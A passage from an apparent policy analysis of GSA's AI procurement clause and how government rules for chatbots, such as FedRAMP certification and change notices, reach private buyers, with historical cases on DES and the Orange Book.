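| Replacement of a model with a minor new version | Make reasonable efforts to offer the new model alongside the old one | At least 15 calendar days before the switch |
| Another company's decision to retire the model | Notify the government and make best efforts to provide the successor | Notice within 5 business days of hearing from that company |

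The largest developers may not have to do much to meet the periods for trying a new model. Zava points out that Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice before retiring a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, and recommended a replacement in the same notice. That is about twice the period GSA set for a major version. The seven-day notice adds more, because a model can change noticeably while its name stays the same.

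The government may also run its own automated tests on the system its staff use. This matters because a vendor could demonstrate a model with one set of instructions and deliver it with another. The tests may cover bias, truthfulness, safety and anything else the government chooses. GSA left "safety" undefined, so an agency could test for dangerous capabilities but doesn't have to. Vendors must make their best efforts to provide the tools for automated testing.

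If an agency dislikes what it finds, it can suspend use of the model "at any time". Under both drafts, a suspension would have lasted until the vendor satisfactorily addressed the performance problems. Will reported that the final wording no longer ties a suspension to a performance problem. GSA gave vendors more protection on costs. If the government ends a contract for cause, the vendor may owe the cost of removing the system, up to 25% of the affected order's value.

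### A vendor relaxes a refusal rule

Suppose a company sells its own chatbot to an agency through GSA. Security professionals have complained that the model refuses too many questions about software flaws. On Monday 2 November 2026, the company releases an update that lets the model answer many of these questions.

The company first has to judge whether the change is material. The update loosens a refusal rule, which is a behavioural constraint, but the duty applies only to a "material change". The company could reasonably stay silent if the model had merely become more willing to discuss wine, but greater willingness to help exploit software flaws is hard to dismiss as immaterial.

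The company made the change deliberately, so it knew about the change by the release date at the latest and has until Monday 9 November to notify the government. In the notice, it must describe the new rule, explain why it made the change and how it evaluated the update, and report any harm it found, such as the model now also writing working attack code. It does not need the government's permission, and the agency's staff may already have been using the updated model for a week.

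The agency may learn of the update earlier if the company delivers it as a new model version, because the company must then try to offer the old and new versions side by side for 15 or 30 days. But a company can also relax a refusal rule by editing the chatbot's system prompt without replacing the model, and the seven-day notice may then be the only one the agency receives. After that notice, the agency can test the live system and suspend it if it is worried.

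The 72-hour rule doesn't apply to relaxing a refusal rule, because that is not in itself a violation. It could apply if the company forgot to send the notice and the omission was serious enough to be a material violation. The company would then have to report the omission to the contracting officer.

The agency could learn of an accidental change much later. If the company weakened the refusals while training the model for something else and only noticed the change on 23 November, it would have until 30 November to send the notice. Staff would have used the weaker version for four weeks. The deadline runs from the day the vendor identifies a change, so a company that tests its updates less carefully may have fewer changes to report.

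There is another gap when a reseller holds the contract. The reseller owes the government the notice, even though the developer changed the model. The developer's own duty under the clause depends on whether it handles government data. If it never sees prompts or responses, as GSA promised for USAi, it might know about the weaker refusals but have no duty to report them, and the reseller's seven days would not begin until the reseller found out. A careful reseller would have its agreement with the developer require quick warning of such changes.

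In all these cases the notice goes to the government. The clause gives the vendor's other customers no right to see it.

### Subcontractors and open models

A flow-down is a contract term that a supplier must pass on to its subcontractors. It can bind firms that never signed a government contract to government terms. Flow-downs caused much of the argument over the June draft. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, warned that the draft's duties would extend through the whole supply chain.

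Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir raised concerns about models that other companies develop, especially open ones. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. Its publisher may have no contract with the government or the supplier and may never see government data, so Nvidia argued that the draft would exclude such models from government work. Bruce Andrews, Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." PSC also called the flow-down terms unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

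GSA largely accepted this argument. The final flow-down requirement covers subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model, but only if they process, transmit or handle government data. A company that only posts a model online is not covered.

Palantir, which sells a platform on which customers can use other companies' models, complained that it was "irrational" to hold a platform provider responsible for everything those models do. GSA did not remove this responsibility. The prime contractor, the company that signs the contract with the government, still has to implement the clause and document how it vetted its subcontractors. In June GSA had required "due diligence" over the companies behind the model. The final clause calls for "best efforts" to conduct it, which may be slightly easier to satisfy because a contractor can try hard and still miss something.

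GSA's treatment of foreign control depends on how open a model is:

- For a fully open model, the public can inspect the architecture, weights, code and data. Contractors do not have to pass on the foreign-control terms.
- The same exception covers open-source components that anyone may use, study, modify and redistribute.
- For an open-weight model, the developer has published the weights but not the training code and data. The exception does not apply.

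The Chinese company DeepSeek, for example, has published the weights of its models but not their full training data, so these models would not qualify as fully open. The distinction makes some sense because outsiders can't check what such a model was trained on. But it is unclear how a contractor could pass terms on to a publisher it has no agreement with. Responsibility probably falls on whichever company hosts the model for the government.

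Some suppliers remain dissatisfied. Ross Nodurft, who leads the Alliance for Digital Innovation, a technology industry group, welcomed many of the improvements but thought some terms could still discourage companies from selling to the public sector. During the summer, companies had warned that they might look for government work outside GSA. If many did, the clause would apply to fewer of the products agencies use.

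### The "unbiased AI principles"

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, limits agencies to language models that follow two principles. Models should be truthful when users ask for facts, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and they should be ideologically neutral. In December 2025, the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to write these principles into contracts.

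GSA's March draft copied much of the executive order's language. It required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to keep their systems neutral and nonpartisan, and named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an "ideological dogma". It also barred them from intentionally building partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs, but omitted the order's exception for judgments that the user prompts or can readily see. A vendor that lost its contract for breaking the principles would have had to pay for the system's removal.

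The principles were still in the June draft, and companies and civil liberties groups objected to them. BSA told GSA that vendors could not feasibly implement them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Center for Democracy & Technology, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Upturn made them a key concern in a joint letter.

In the final clause, GSA removed the list of principles and the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. Vendors must now make "reasonable efforts" to build models that prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" when users want facts or analysis. The new wording keeps most of the truthfulness principle but drops the explicit demand for neutrality. Tillipman responded with "Hallelujah" and said the changes reflected how technically and contractually unworkable the requirement had been.

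Two remaining provisions could still matter. The clause no longer lists the "unbiased AI principles", but vendors must still provide related documents and testing methods if the government asks. The government may also test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry, the Electronic Frontier Foundation's legal director, supported testing for bias but said she did not know exactly what that phrase meant. She worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and then refuse to work with the vendor.

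Quinn Anex-Ries, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, thought the shorter version would do significantly less harm but that officials could still use its broad wording to pressure vendors. Officials can also suspend a model at any time, so they might not need to prove a breach to apply that pressure. The executive order remains in force whatever GSA puts in its contracts, and the Pentagon issued its own guidance on the principles in October 2026.

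## How one buyer's rules can reach other customers

Rules for government chatbots bind the agencies that use them and the vendors that sell them. A hospital or a bank doesn't sign these government contracts, so the rules can affect its chatbot only indirectly.

### Five routes

Suppose a federal agency will buy a chatbot only if administrators can export a full log of what staff typed and what the model answered. A hospital group is thinking of buying from the same vendor. The agency's rule could reach the hospital in five ways:

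1. The vendor sells one build of the chatbot to everyone, so the hospital gets log export too. This fails if the vendor keeps a separate version for government.
2. The vendor shows the hospital the security evidence it prepared for the agency, and the hospital's reviewers rely on it. This fails if the evidence describes a version the hospital can't buy, or leaves out something the hospital needs.
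3. The agency's contract makes the vendor pass the rule on to its suppliers, and one of them also works for the hospital. This fails if the supplier falls outside the contract term, or follows the rule only on government work.
4. Patients sue the hospital after a leak, and a court or a statute treats the government standard as reasonable care. This fails if the law doesn't recognise the standard, if following it costs more than the protection is worth, or if the law doesn't cover the harm.
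5. The hospital takes the agency's use of the chatbot as a sign of quality and asks few questions of its own. This fails if the hospital has better information, or if its managers think the government's needs are too different from theirs.

GSA's AI clause requires only those subcontractors that handle government data to accept its terms, which limits how far its rules can spread through suppliers. A cloud host that builds better logs for government work could also offer them to its private clients, but the clause doesn't require it to. Like a vendor, the host would have to choose between selling everyone the same product and keeping a separate version for government.

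### When a vendor puts a control in every copy

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) analyses this choice for companies that face European Union regulation. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU market. If it stays, it can sell a compliant product worldwide, or make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. The more it costs to keep two versions, the more likely the company is to sell the compliant one everywhere.

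The same reasoning works for the rules of one large customer. Let *c* be what a control costs private users, counting the sales that the vendor loses because of it. Let *v* be what the control is worth to those users, and *d* the cost of keeping a second build for the government. The vendor does better to put the control in every copy when

*c* − *v* < *d*

The table compares a cheap control, audit export, with an expensive one, a three-month delay before each release for extra safety tests. All the numbers are invented and are in millions of dollars a year.

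| | Audit export | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cost for private users (*c*) | 1 | 200 |
| Value to private users (*v*) | 4 | 20 |
| Net cost (*c* − *v*) | −3 | 180 |
| Cost of a second build (*d*) | 10 | 10 |
| Vendor's cheaper choice | One build for everyone | A separate government build |

Private users get audit export in this example, but the vendor would offer it even without government customers because private users value it at more than it costs. A government rule changes what private users get only when its net cost is above zero but below the cost of a second build, which is 10 here. Suppose the government wants vendors to keep logs for two years, while most companies would prefer six months. If the longer period had a net cost of 4, the vendor would keep everyone's logs for two years rather than maintain two builds.

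The vendor withholds the new model from the government until testing is finished but sells it to everyone else immediately. Private users then benefit from the tests only if the testers find a fault that the vendor fixes in both the government and private versions.

A vendor can also turn the government down. If the contract brought in only $5 million a year, the vendor would lose money by maintaining a separate build that costs $10 million, and it would lose far more by delaying every release.

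If a vendor already runs a separate government version for another reason, such as rules on where data may be stored, adding one more difference between the versions may cost very little. If that cost fell from 10 to 1, the vendor would keep the two-year log rule in the government version only.

This calculation undervalues controls on catastrophic risk in particular, because *v* counts only what customers would pay for. A hospital benefits from its own audit logs, but if a safety test stops a stranger from using the model to make a pathogen, most of the people it protects aren't customers. Suppose the three-month delay had a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing $1 trillion of damage. Its expected benefit would be $1 billion, five times its cost to private users, but two builds would still be cheaper for the vendor. Fear of lawsuits or reputational damage, or its managers' own concern about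 the risk, could lead the vendor to delay anyway, but the government's purchasing rules would not be the reason.

### OpenAI's government and commercial products

OpenAI already keeps a separate version of its service for government agencies. In April 2026, it announced that ChatGPT Enterprise and its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, had passed FedRAMP's faster 20x process at the moderate level (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* explains that government API customers must send every request to a dedicated address, and that their software gets an error message if it uses the ordinary commercial one.

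As of late November 2026, the government version also lacked several features:

- On the web, ChatGPT offered only its basic chat mode.
- Web search used pages that OpenAI had stored earlier, so results could be out of date.
- iPhone users had to sign in through a browser.
- Specialised models for life science, images and speech were not yet available.

OpenAI warns these customers that its commercial release announcements may not apply to them, because features and models can arrive at different times.

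In both versions, OpenAI also promises not to train on customers' data and applies the same retention policies. Both include the Compliance API, a tool that exports time-stamped records of conversations and uploaded files. OpenAI introduced it for customers in finance, healthcare and legal services as well as government, so, like the audit export in the table, it has private demand of its own. By contrast, OpenAI runs the government version with "additional access restrictions" that its standard business customers don't have, though it doesn't describe them in detail. The cost comparison would suggest roughly this division, with both groups of customers getting the control that companies want and only the government getting the extra restrictions.

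OpenAI says it wants the two versions to be as similar as possible. In the April announcement it promised to keep "narrowing the gap" between them, and in a July version of its product guide it called ChatGPT for FedRAMP "a configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise". But it is narrowing the gap by adding commercial features to the government product. OpenAI doesn't mention in either document a control that it first built for the government and then gave to everyone.

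A government rule could still spread through these products because both versions use the same flagship GPT models. If the government demanded a limit that OpenAI had to train into the model itself, OpenAI would need to maintain a second model to spare its other customers. That could cost much more than switching off a feature, so a modest limit on capability might reach everyone. A filter that runs outside the model would be much easier to apply to government users alone.

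### The federal policy of sharing one product

The White House budget office did not want separate versions for government. Shalanda Young, its director at the time, wrote in a July 2024 memo (M-24-15), *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)*, that FedRAMP should not "incentivize or require" cloud companies to create separate products for federal use (Young, 2024). She argued that agencies benefit from the money and attention companies put into their main products, and that companies have reasons to build what they learn from FedRAMP into those products, "benefiting all customers". In a passage on monitoring, she also wrote that agencies should generally use the same infrastructure as a company's commercial customers.

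So spreading government security practices to private customers was an official goal. It still appears to be one, since FedRAMP includes the memo on the website for its 2026 rules.

FedRAMP's older process, Rev5, typically requires a company to set up separate staff and infrastructure for a government-only product, or "gov cloud", according to an explanation FedRAMP published while drafting the 2026 rules. The newer 20x process is supposed to let many companies certify their existing commercial service instead, though it was not open to companies that run their own infrastructure or to those seeking the highest level. 20x makes a single product possible but doesn't ensure it, since OpenAI went through the process and still ended up with a separate version.

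Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, may have come closer. In September 2025, Government Executive (2025) quoted the company as offering protections to federal users "straight from our public platform". In May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) renamed its authorizations "certifications" and replaced its low, moderate and high levels with classes, of which Class C is closest to moderate. Will (2026) reported in *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* that around the start of November, Perplexity became the first company to earn a Class C certification under the complete 20x rules. OpenAI's certification is also Class C, but it dates from the pilot stage. GSA and the Department of Agriculture can now use the Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform.

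These agencies may not get the same build as private companies. Perplexity refers to its "certified environment", which could mean a separate one. But an unofficial copy of Perplexity's help page *Getting started with FedRAMP 20x Secure Configuration* describes the recommended setup as choices in the ordinary Enterprise settings, where administrators turn on single sign-on, restrict public sharing, approve outside connections and enable audit logs where they are available.

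If that is how the product works, private companies have access to much the same controls, but an administrator can leave them off. Some customers can't turn on all of them. Perplexity provides audit logs only to Enterprise organisations with at least 50 seats or at least one subscriber to its Enterprise Max plan, so a clinic with ten ordinary seats doesn't get them. A vendor can therefore sometimes use price tiers to treat customers differently, without a second build. Even a control that businesses want and that is cheap to provide may reach only the larger ones.

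### Reusing the security evidence

Under the 2024 memo, a federal agency must presume that an existing FedRAMP assessment is adequate at the same or a lower level of risk. It can ask for more if it has a "demonstrable need" or finds the evidence seriously deficient. In April, OpenAI advertised that agencies could review its materials "without starting from scratch".

The evidence may also help with state governments. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) lists both of the company's FedRAMP products at Level 2 of TX-RAMP, the Texas programme for checking cloud services that state bodies use. OpenAI doesn't explain whether Texas relied on the federal evidence or did its own review. Either way, OpenAI lists the Texas certification only for its government versions, so this looks like reuse by a second government.

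Private customers get different evidence. OpenAI's commercial products have a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines whether a company's controls worked over a period of time, and most also meet two international standards for managing security and privacy. None of the listed commercial products has a FedRAMP certification. FedRAMP assesses a company's government cloud and its commercial cloud as separate services. Elevate Consult, a consultancy that helps companies through the process, reported that FedRAMP staff confirmed this at a meeting in April 2026, using Amazon's two clouds as the example. A bank that buys ordinary ChatGPT Enterprise therefore can't assume that the FedRAMP evidence describes the product it is buying.

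Government buyers are also likely to rely on some evidence produced for private customers. Young told FedRAMP to accept widely recognised outside certifications, mainly for lower-risk services. In early 2026 FedRAMP proposed giving companies a temporary entry-level status if they met some of its requirements and had already passed an independent audit such as SOC 2, according to Crowell & Moring's *FedRAMP Proposes Updates to Authorization Process*. Under such a scheme, the audits that private buyers ask for would become part of the government's baseline.

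Little public data exists on how much reuse happens, even among agencies. In May 2026, FedRAMP's *Perplexity Enterprise and API Platform* listing showed one agency authorization and no reuses. FedRAMP also records a single authorization for OpenAI's service. These counts probably understate use. FedRAMP says agencies have widely used products from the 20x pilot but that it lacks the data to show this. In July, it stopped displaying reuse figures publicly.

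### Laws that reward following a standard

A government standard can matter to a company that never sells to the government if following it helps the company in court. Ohio's Data Protection Act, passed in 2018, is an example. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business that followed a recognised security framework before a data breach has an affirmative defence, meaning one it must prove itself. The listed frameworks include FedRAMP's, several from NIST and the international ISO 27000 family.

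Suppose a thief steals patients' names and Social Security numbers from an Ohio hospital's chatbot logs, and the patients sue for negligence. To use the defence, the hospital must show that it had a written security programme, complied with it, and reasonably conformed to one of the frameworks. The programme must also be appropriate given the hospital's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data and the cost of better tools. When a framework's publisher revises it, the hospital has a year to conform to the new version.

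The legal defence depends on the hospital's whole programme, so buying a FedRAMP-certified chatbot would not be enough, though the certificate might help to show that one part of the programme was sound. The defence also applies only to tort claims, such as negligence, so the patients could still sue for breach of contract. It would not help if the chatbot gave a doctor dangerous advice, because no data breach would have occurred.

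Lawyers have doubted how much companies would gain from the Ohio law. The law firm Vorys' *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* points out that many of the frameworks have no standard certificate, which makes conformity hard to prove. FedRAMP is an exception, at least for cloud services. *Ohio's Data Protection Act*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, adds that the law is voluntary, so its influence depends on whether businesses think the defence is worth the expense.

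At least two states have done something similar for AI, using NIST's work on AI risk. Colorado's original AI law required companies that used AI for important decisions about people to take reasonable care. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could demonstrate this by running a risk programme consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. That came close to making a federal document the legal definition of reasonable care. But Colorado's governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The new law drops the duty of care, the required risk programme and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect in January 2027 unless a lawsuit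 by xAI delays it.

Texas still has such a provision, but lawyers could read it in two ways. DLA Piper (2025) presents substantial compliance with NIST's profile for generative AI, a version of the framework for systems such as chatbots, as a safe harbour of its own. The Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025) seems narrower. It protects a company that discovers its own violation through means such as testing, feedback from others or an internal review. The company can rely on the internal review only if it complies with NIST's profile or another recognised framework. On this reading, a company that followed the profile but learned of its violation from the attorney general would have no defence under that provision.

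The Texas law also gives developers little reason to change how they test for catastrophic risk. Many of its prohibitions depend on the intent of an AI developer or user, such as an intent to encourage crimes or discriminate unlawfully. A developer who carelessly released a model that could help with a weapon might not violate them. Only the attorney general can sue, the company first gets 60 days to fix the problem, and the maximum penalty for a violation it can't fix is $200,000. The state can't collect a penalty over a system that nobody has deployed.

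These laws reward companies for following general frameworks for security and risk management. None of them treats use on GenAI.mil or compliance with GSA's AI clause as proof of reasonable care.

### Green buildings in California

Most accounts of government buying power rely on examples, but Simcoe and Toffel (2014), in *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, measured the effect of one kind of rule. During the 2000s, some California cities required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually LEED, a certification run by a non-profit group. Simcoe and Toffel tested whether private developers also registered more buildings for LEED, even though the rules didn't apply to them.

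Simcoe and Toffel started with data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008. Cities that adopted such rules were larger, richer and more environmentally minded, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. They therefore matched 26 cities that had the rules with 180 that didn't, using population and the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a sign of residents' environmental preferences. They excluded the four largest cities, which had no good matches, and cities that also imposed green rules on private buildings.

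Cities with a green purchasing rule had about 2.1 more private LEED registrations than matched cities for each year the rule was in force, nearly 30% of the average city's total of 7.4 for the whole period. Developers in neighbouring cities without such rules also registered about 12% more buildings. This makes it less likely that the effect came from officials quietly favouring green projects when issuing permits.

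The evidence is weaker when Simcoe and Toffel look at how each city changed after it adopted a rule. The upward trend was statistically significant among the larger group of neighbours but not in the 26 cities. The effect was probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Simcoe and Toffel also looked at why the cities' rules had this effect. They found that the number of architects, contractors and other professionals with LEED training grew. They think developers had been waiting for trained professionals while the professionals waited for customers, and that the cities' own demand helped to end the wait. Two other explanations didn't fit the results. If the rules had worked by making developers aware of LEED, the effect should have been larger in greener cities, where people were more willing to pay for it, but it wasn't. If the rules had mainly lowered suppliers' prices, small cities with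 little competition should have gained the most, but they didn't.

The LEED study cautions against applying its result to markets where the government buys little, customers gain few direct benefits, or the standard is already mature. Governments accounted for about a quarter of American spending on building maintenance and repair, but they are probably a much smaller part of the chatbot market. Owners of LEED buildings could charge higher rents, which makes LEED more like audit export than like a delayed release. Single sign-on and security audits were also well established before FedRAMP asked AI vendors for them, so the government had less of a deadlock to break.

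Independent testing for dangerous capabilities is a better match in one respect, because it is new and needs scarce specialists. If agencies required these tests before buying a model, more firms might learn to do them, and other buyers could then hire those firms. But private buyers would still gain little directly from the tests.

The study would also be hard to repeat for software. Simcoe and Toffel could compare one city with another, but a chatbot vendor usually sells the same products across the country, so there is no obvious group of customers outside the government's influence.

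### Private buyers and the FedRAMP label

Vendors often claim that FedRAMP also impresses private customers. In IT Brew's *What FedRAMP certifications could mean for private sector dealings*, Matt Waxman, chief product officer of the software company Precisely, says mentioning FedRAMP is "extremely helpful" when customers review his company's security. Rob McCormick, who runs the federal contractor Avatara, describes FedRAMP as a good guide to what a mature security practice looks like.

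Both men have an interest in the label. Precisely has been through the process twice, and IT Brew cites an estimate that it can cost a company from $150,000 to more than $2 million. An executive who has approved that expense has good reason to say it helps with other sales. IT Brew quotes no private buyers. Ryan Steelberg, chief executive of Veritone, an AI company that also sells to government agencies, doubted that FedRAMP speeds up sales and advised companies to find a government customer before paying for it.

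Waxman's account is more useful on what private customers receive. He says companies typically run the certified product in a government cloud that private customers can't use, but that the company's improved internal practices protect all its customers. This seems plausible, because a vendor that trains its engineers to respond to break-ins faster has little reason to let them respond slowly when a bank is affected. But outsiders can't easily check whether practices carry over, and OpenAI's extra access restrictions show that some stay in the government version.

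Federal officials describe the label more modestly than some vendors do. Young wrote that a FedRAMP authorization is "not an endorsement of a product or service", and FedRAMP says that certification "does not determine how secure a cloud service provider is". Its classes mainly reflect how much information a company shares and how much monitoring and reporting it commits to. Many private buyers may nevertheless misread Class C as a safety grade.

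### The vendor's decision to release a model

None of this gives a leading developer an obvious reason to treat government rules as enough when it decides whether to release a model. The timing alone makes that unlikely, because OpenAI's commercial customers can get a model or feature before its FedRAMP customers do. In those cases, OpenAI has already judged the model fit for release before it reaches the government version.

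FedRAMP doesn't usually judge individual models either. Young wanted companies to change a certified service without asking for approval each time, while FedRAMP monitored how they managed changes. OpenAI says it is adding features to its government version through change notices. A vendor could therefore stay certified for years and replace the model several times without any federal security reviewer deciding that any of those models was safe to release.

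The rules could matter more at a company that builds a product on someone else's model. Such a company may have no programme to test for dangerous capabilities and may assume that the developer has done so. A FedRAMP assessment could then be the most demanding review the product gets, and managers might reasonably treat passing it as the last step before launch. They would rely on the developer's tests for everything the assessment leaves out.

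Simcoe and Toffel suggest, but did not test, another way a purchasing rule could lower standards. If a rule sets a sharp threshold for acceptable products, suppliers who would have done better may do just enough to pass. A vendor might stop improving its audit logs once they satisfy FedRAMP. It would have less reason to cut back its tests of whether its models help with biological weapons, because FedRAMP doesn't assess those tests. The pressure to cut them would have to come from elsewhere, such as a rival that releases its models sooner, or customers who see the certificate and stop asking what else the vendor has tested.

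## Earlier government computing rules and what private buyers took from them

Federal agencies set rules for commercial computing products decades before they bought chatbots. Six of those efforts are old enough to show which rules private companies adopted and whether the rules protected anyone. It is harder to tell whether companies adopted them because the government had, since many had their own reasons to want the same things.

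### The Data Encryption Standard

In 1972 the National Bureau of Standards, now called NIST, decided that federal agencies needed a common way to encrypt sensitive but unclassified data. It asked the public for algorithms in 1973 and again in 1974. The only acceptable candidate came from IBM, which agreed to let others use it without paying royalties. In January 1977 the bureau published it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). Agencies had to use DES when they encrypted unclassified data, but it was optional for private companies.

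Banks used the Data Encryption Standard (DES) to protect the PINs that customers typed into cash machines and to stop anyone from altering large transfers between banks. The American National Standards Institute made it a voluntary industry standard in 1981. By 1997, about 46% of the roughly 1,600 encryption products on sale worldwide used DES, according to *The Economic Impacts of NIST's Data Encryption Standard (DES) Program* (Leech and Chinworth, 2001), a study that NIST commissioned.

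Smid and Branstad, who both worked at the bureau, wrote in *The Data Encryption Standard* (1988) that companies chose DES partly because "Government endorsement implies an approved degree of security". This is plausible for the 1970s, when few people outside the intelligence agencies could judge an encryption algorithm and most vendors kept theirs secret. The government also pushed banks toward DES more directly. In 1984 the Treasury required all its electronic payment messages to carry proof that nobody had altered them, and it certified only equipment that used DES.

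Companies had wanted something like the Data Encryption Standard (DES) before the government offered it. IBM began its encryption research in the 1960s, partly because banks were asking for it, and a smaller firm, Atalla, was working on similar products. Their systems were incompatible, which put customers off. The companies broadly agreed that they needed a common standard, so the government may mainly have helped them get one sooner.

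Leech and Chinworth tried to measure how much that head start was worth. They planned to survey encryption companies, but the companies couldn't reconstruct what they would have done 20 years earlier, and a second survey about later years produced no useful replies. In interviews, people from the industry guessed that without the government, companies would have agreed on a standard between six months and six years later. Leech and Chinworth calculated the benefits for delays of three and six years, using the money that banks saved by handling transactions electronically:

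annual saving = electronic transactions × (cost on paper − cost by computer)

In 1977, the average large bank saved 22 cents on each of about 30,000 electronic deposits and 2 cents on each of about 158,000 electronic withdrawals. That comes to roughly $9,700 per bank, or $6 million for the country's 615 large banks. After adding small banks and later years, Leech and Chinworth estimated that DES had been worth 58 times its cost to the government assuming a three-year delay without it, and 145 times assuming a six-year delay.

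These figures are probably much too high. The calculation credits DES with everything banks saved through electronic deposits and withdrawals in those years, as if none of the transactions would have happened without it. The study counts a full year of savings for 1977, which can't be right, because DES took effect only in July of that year and the bureau validated just two products that used it. Leech and Chinworth also acknowledge that they projected cost ratios from the late 1990s back to the 1970s, when computers were less efficient.

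Better evidence comes from what people in the industry said and did. A source involved in IBM's early work said that without DES, even IBM would not have been eager to use its own algorithm. When NIST asked in 1987 whether to keep the standard, 31 of 33 respondents said yes. The evidence is fairly strong that the government made banks settle on one algorithm sooner, but nobody has a good estimate of how much that was worth.

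DES was also weaker than it needed to be. A DES key is 56 bits long, which allows about 72 quadrillion possible keys. In 1975 the cryptographer Martin Hellman warned the bureau that an intelligence agency could build a machine with a million chips, each trying a million keys a second, for about $20 million. It would try every key in 20 hours. Vendors and users who met in 1976 to discuss the problem agreed that a longer key would have cost little more. But they thought 56 bits would be enough for 10 to 15 years, and some worried that the government would not let them export anything stronger.

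In July 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation found a DES key in 56 hours with a machine that cost less than $250,000. NIST had reaffirmed DES as recently as 1993 and had started looking for a replacement only in 1997. It adopted the Advanced Encryption Standard in 2001, after what CyberScoop's *NIST estimates $250 billion economic impact from its encryption standard* describes as a collaboration with the wider cryptography community. DES had protected banks well against ordinary thieves for most of two decades, but its popularity didn't fix its short key, and it gave customers a reason to keep using it. Banks told NIST during its reviews that they had invested heavily in DES and would suffer if the government dropped it.

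### The Orange Book

In the 1970s the Defense Department wanted computers that could hold secret files while serving people not cleared to read them. It first paid contractors to build special systems. Toward the end of the decade it decided instead to publish security criteria for ordinary commercial products and to evaluate any product a vendor submitted. The criteria came out in August 1983 and were called the Orange Book after their cover. A new centre inside the National Security Agency (NSA) carried out the evaluations.

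The Orange Book sorted products into classes. These were the most important ones for buyers:

- **C2**: Each user logs in individually, owners decide who may open their files, and the system records what users do. It also clears old data from storage before another user can reach it.
- **B1**: The system labels files by classification and stops people without the right clearance from reading them, even if the owner wants to share.
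- **B2 and B3**: The vendor must also build the system so that evaluators can analyse its protections in depth.
- **A1**: The vendor uses mathematical proof to show that the design satisfies a formal definition of security.

*The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the centre expected vendors to start at C2 and move up quickly. Its staff believed that companies as well as the military would want the stronger protections, and they called B1 "training wheels". Steven Lipner reviewed the Orange Book before its release and later managed a project at Digital Equipment Corporation that aimed for A1.

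Very few customers wanted systems rated B2 or higher. By 1990 vendors had completed 12 evaluations at C2, but only two general-purpose operating systems had reached B2 or higher. Digital Equipment cancelled its A1 system that year because Lipner didn't think it would sell. IBM built a B2 operating system for personal computers, then stopped marketing it and gave it to a security consultancy. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original version of its A1 system. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% compared with B3.

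Some government agencies asked for strong security when they invited bids and then dropped the requirement. Evaluations could take years, so a highly rated product was often slow and outdated by the time an agency could buy it. Commercial customers had even less use for the higher security classes, because they didn't sort their staff and files by military clearance.

The government then lowered its aim with a 1987 policy that required agencies handling national security information to use C2 systems by 1992. Officials promoted it with the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner counts 76 completed evaluations from 1984 to 1998, including repeat evaluations of new versions. Of these, 32 were at C2, 28 at B1 and only 15 at B2 or above. More than a third came in 1994 and 1995, after the deadline.

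Most vendors submitted their standard operating systems for C2 evaluation, so private customers who bought the same product as an agency got the same login, access and audit controls. Microsoft told customers in its *C2 Security Overview* that it had designed Windows NT Server to meet the C2 requirements. Faigin (2013), in *Musings on a Book of Orange*, cites "C2 by '92" as one reason Windows NT had stronger security than earlier versions of Windows. NT became the basis for all modern Windows systems.

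Vendors might have added these features anyway, since before 1983 companies were already buying add-on products that controlled access to IBM mainframes. A draft of the Orange Book named three of these products as likely candidates for C2. But one of them, IBM's own RACF, received only a C1 rating in 1984, apparently because it didn't clear old data from storage before reuse. IBM's engineers thought clearing it would slow the computer too much. A competing product did clear the data and earned C2. So the government was asking for at least one feature that the market leader had chosen to leave out.

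Lipner calls it an open question whether vendors would have added the C2 features without the programme. There is little evidence that private buyers asked for C2 by name. The National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991) found that familiarity with the Orange Book was uneven among manufacturers, managers, auditors and users. One commenter on Faigin's post, who had taken part in the programme, thought "C2 by '92" did nothing to deliver well-assured systems. The commenter saw the real benefit in engineers learning about security through the evaluations and taking that knowledge to other companies. LEED spread in California in a similar way, through trained architects and builders. There is moderate evidence that the government caused C2 features to spread.

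C2 was designed to stop one user of a shared computer from reading another's files, and it did little about the attacks that became common in the 1990s. Schaefer points out in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that the Orange Book's classes were written for stand-alone computers. As late as the summer of 1996, the C2 rating of Windows NT applied only to a machine with no network connection and its floppy disk drives disabled. Microsoft later obtained a C2 rating for NT 4.0 on networks, according to its *Windows NT C2 Evaluations*.

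By the late 1990s, independent researchers were finding security flaws in commercial software, and Lipner reports that evaluated products "fared no better under attack than any others". Much of the evaluation work had gone into documents. Even for C2, evaluators demanded detailed descriptions of how a product worked, which vendors hired contractors to write after the engineers had finished. In 2014, the American body that had taken over the evaluations concluded that broad reviews of operating systems were not worth their cost.

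### The federal desktop configuration

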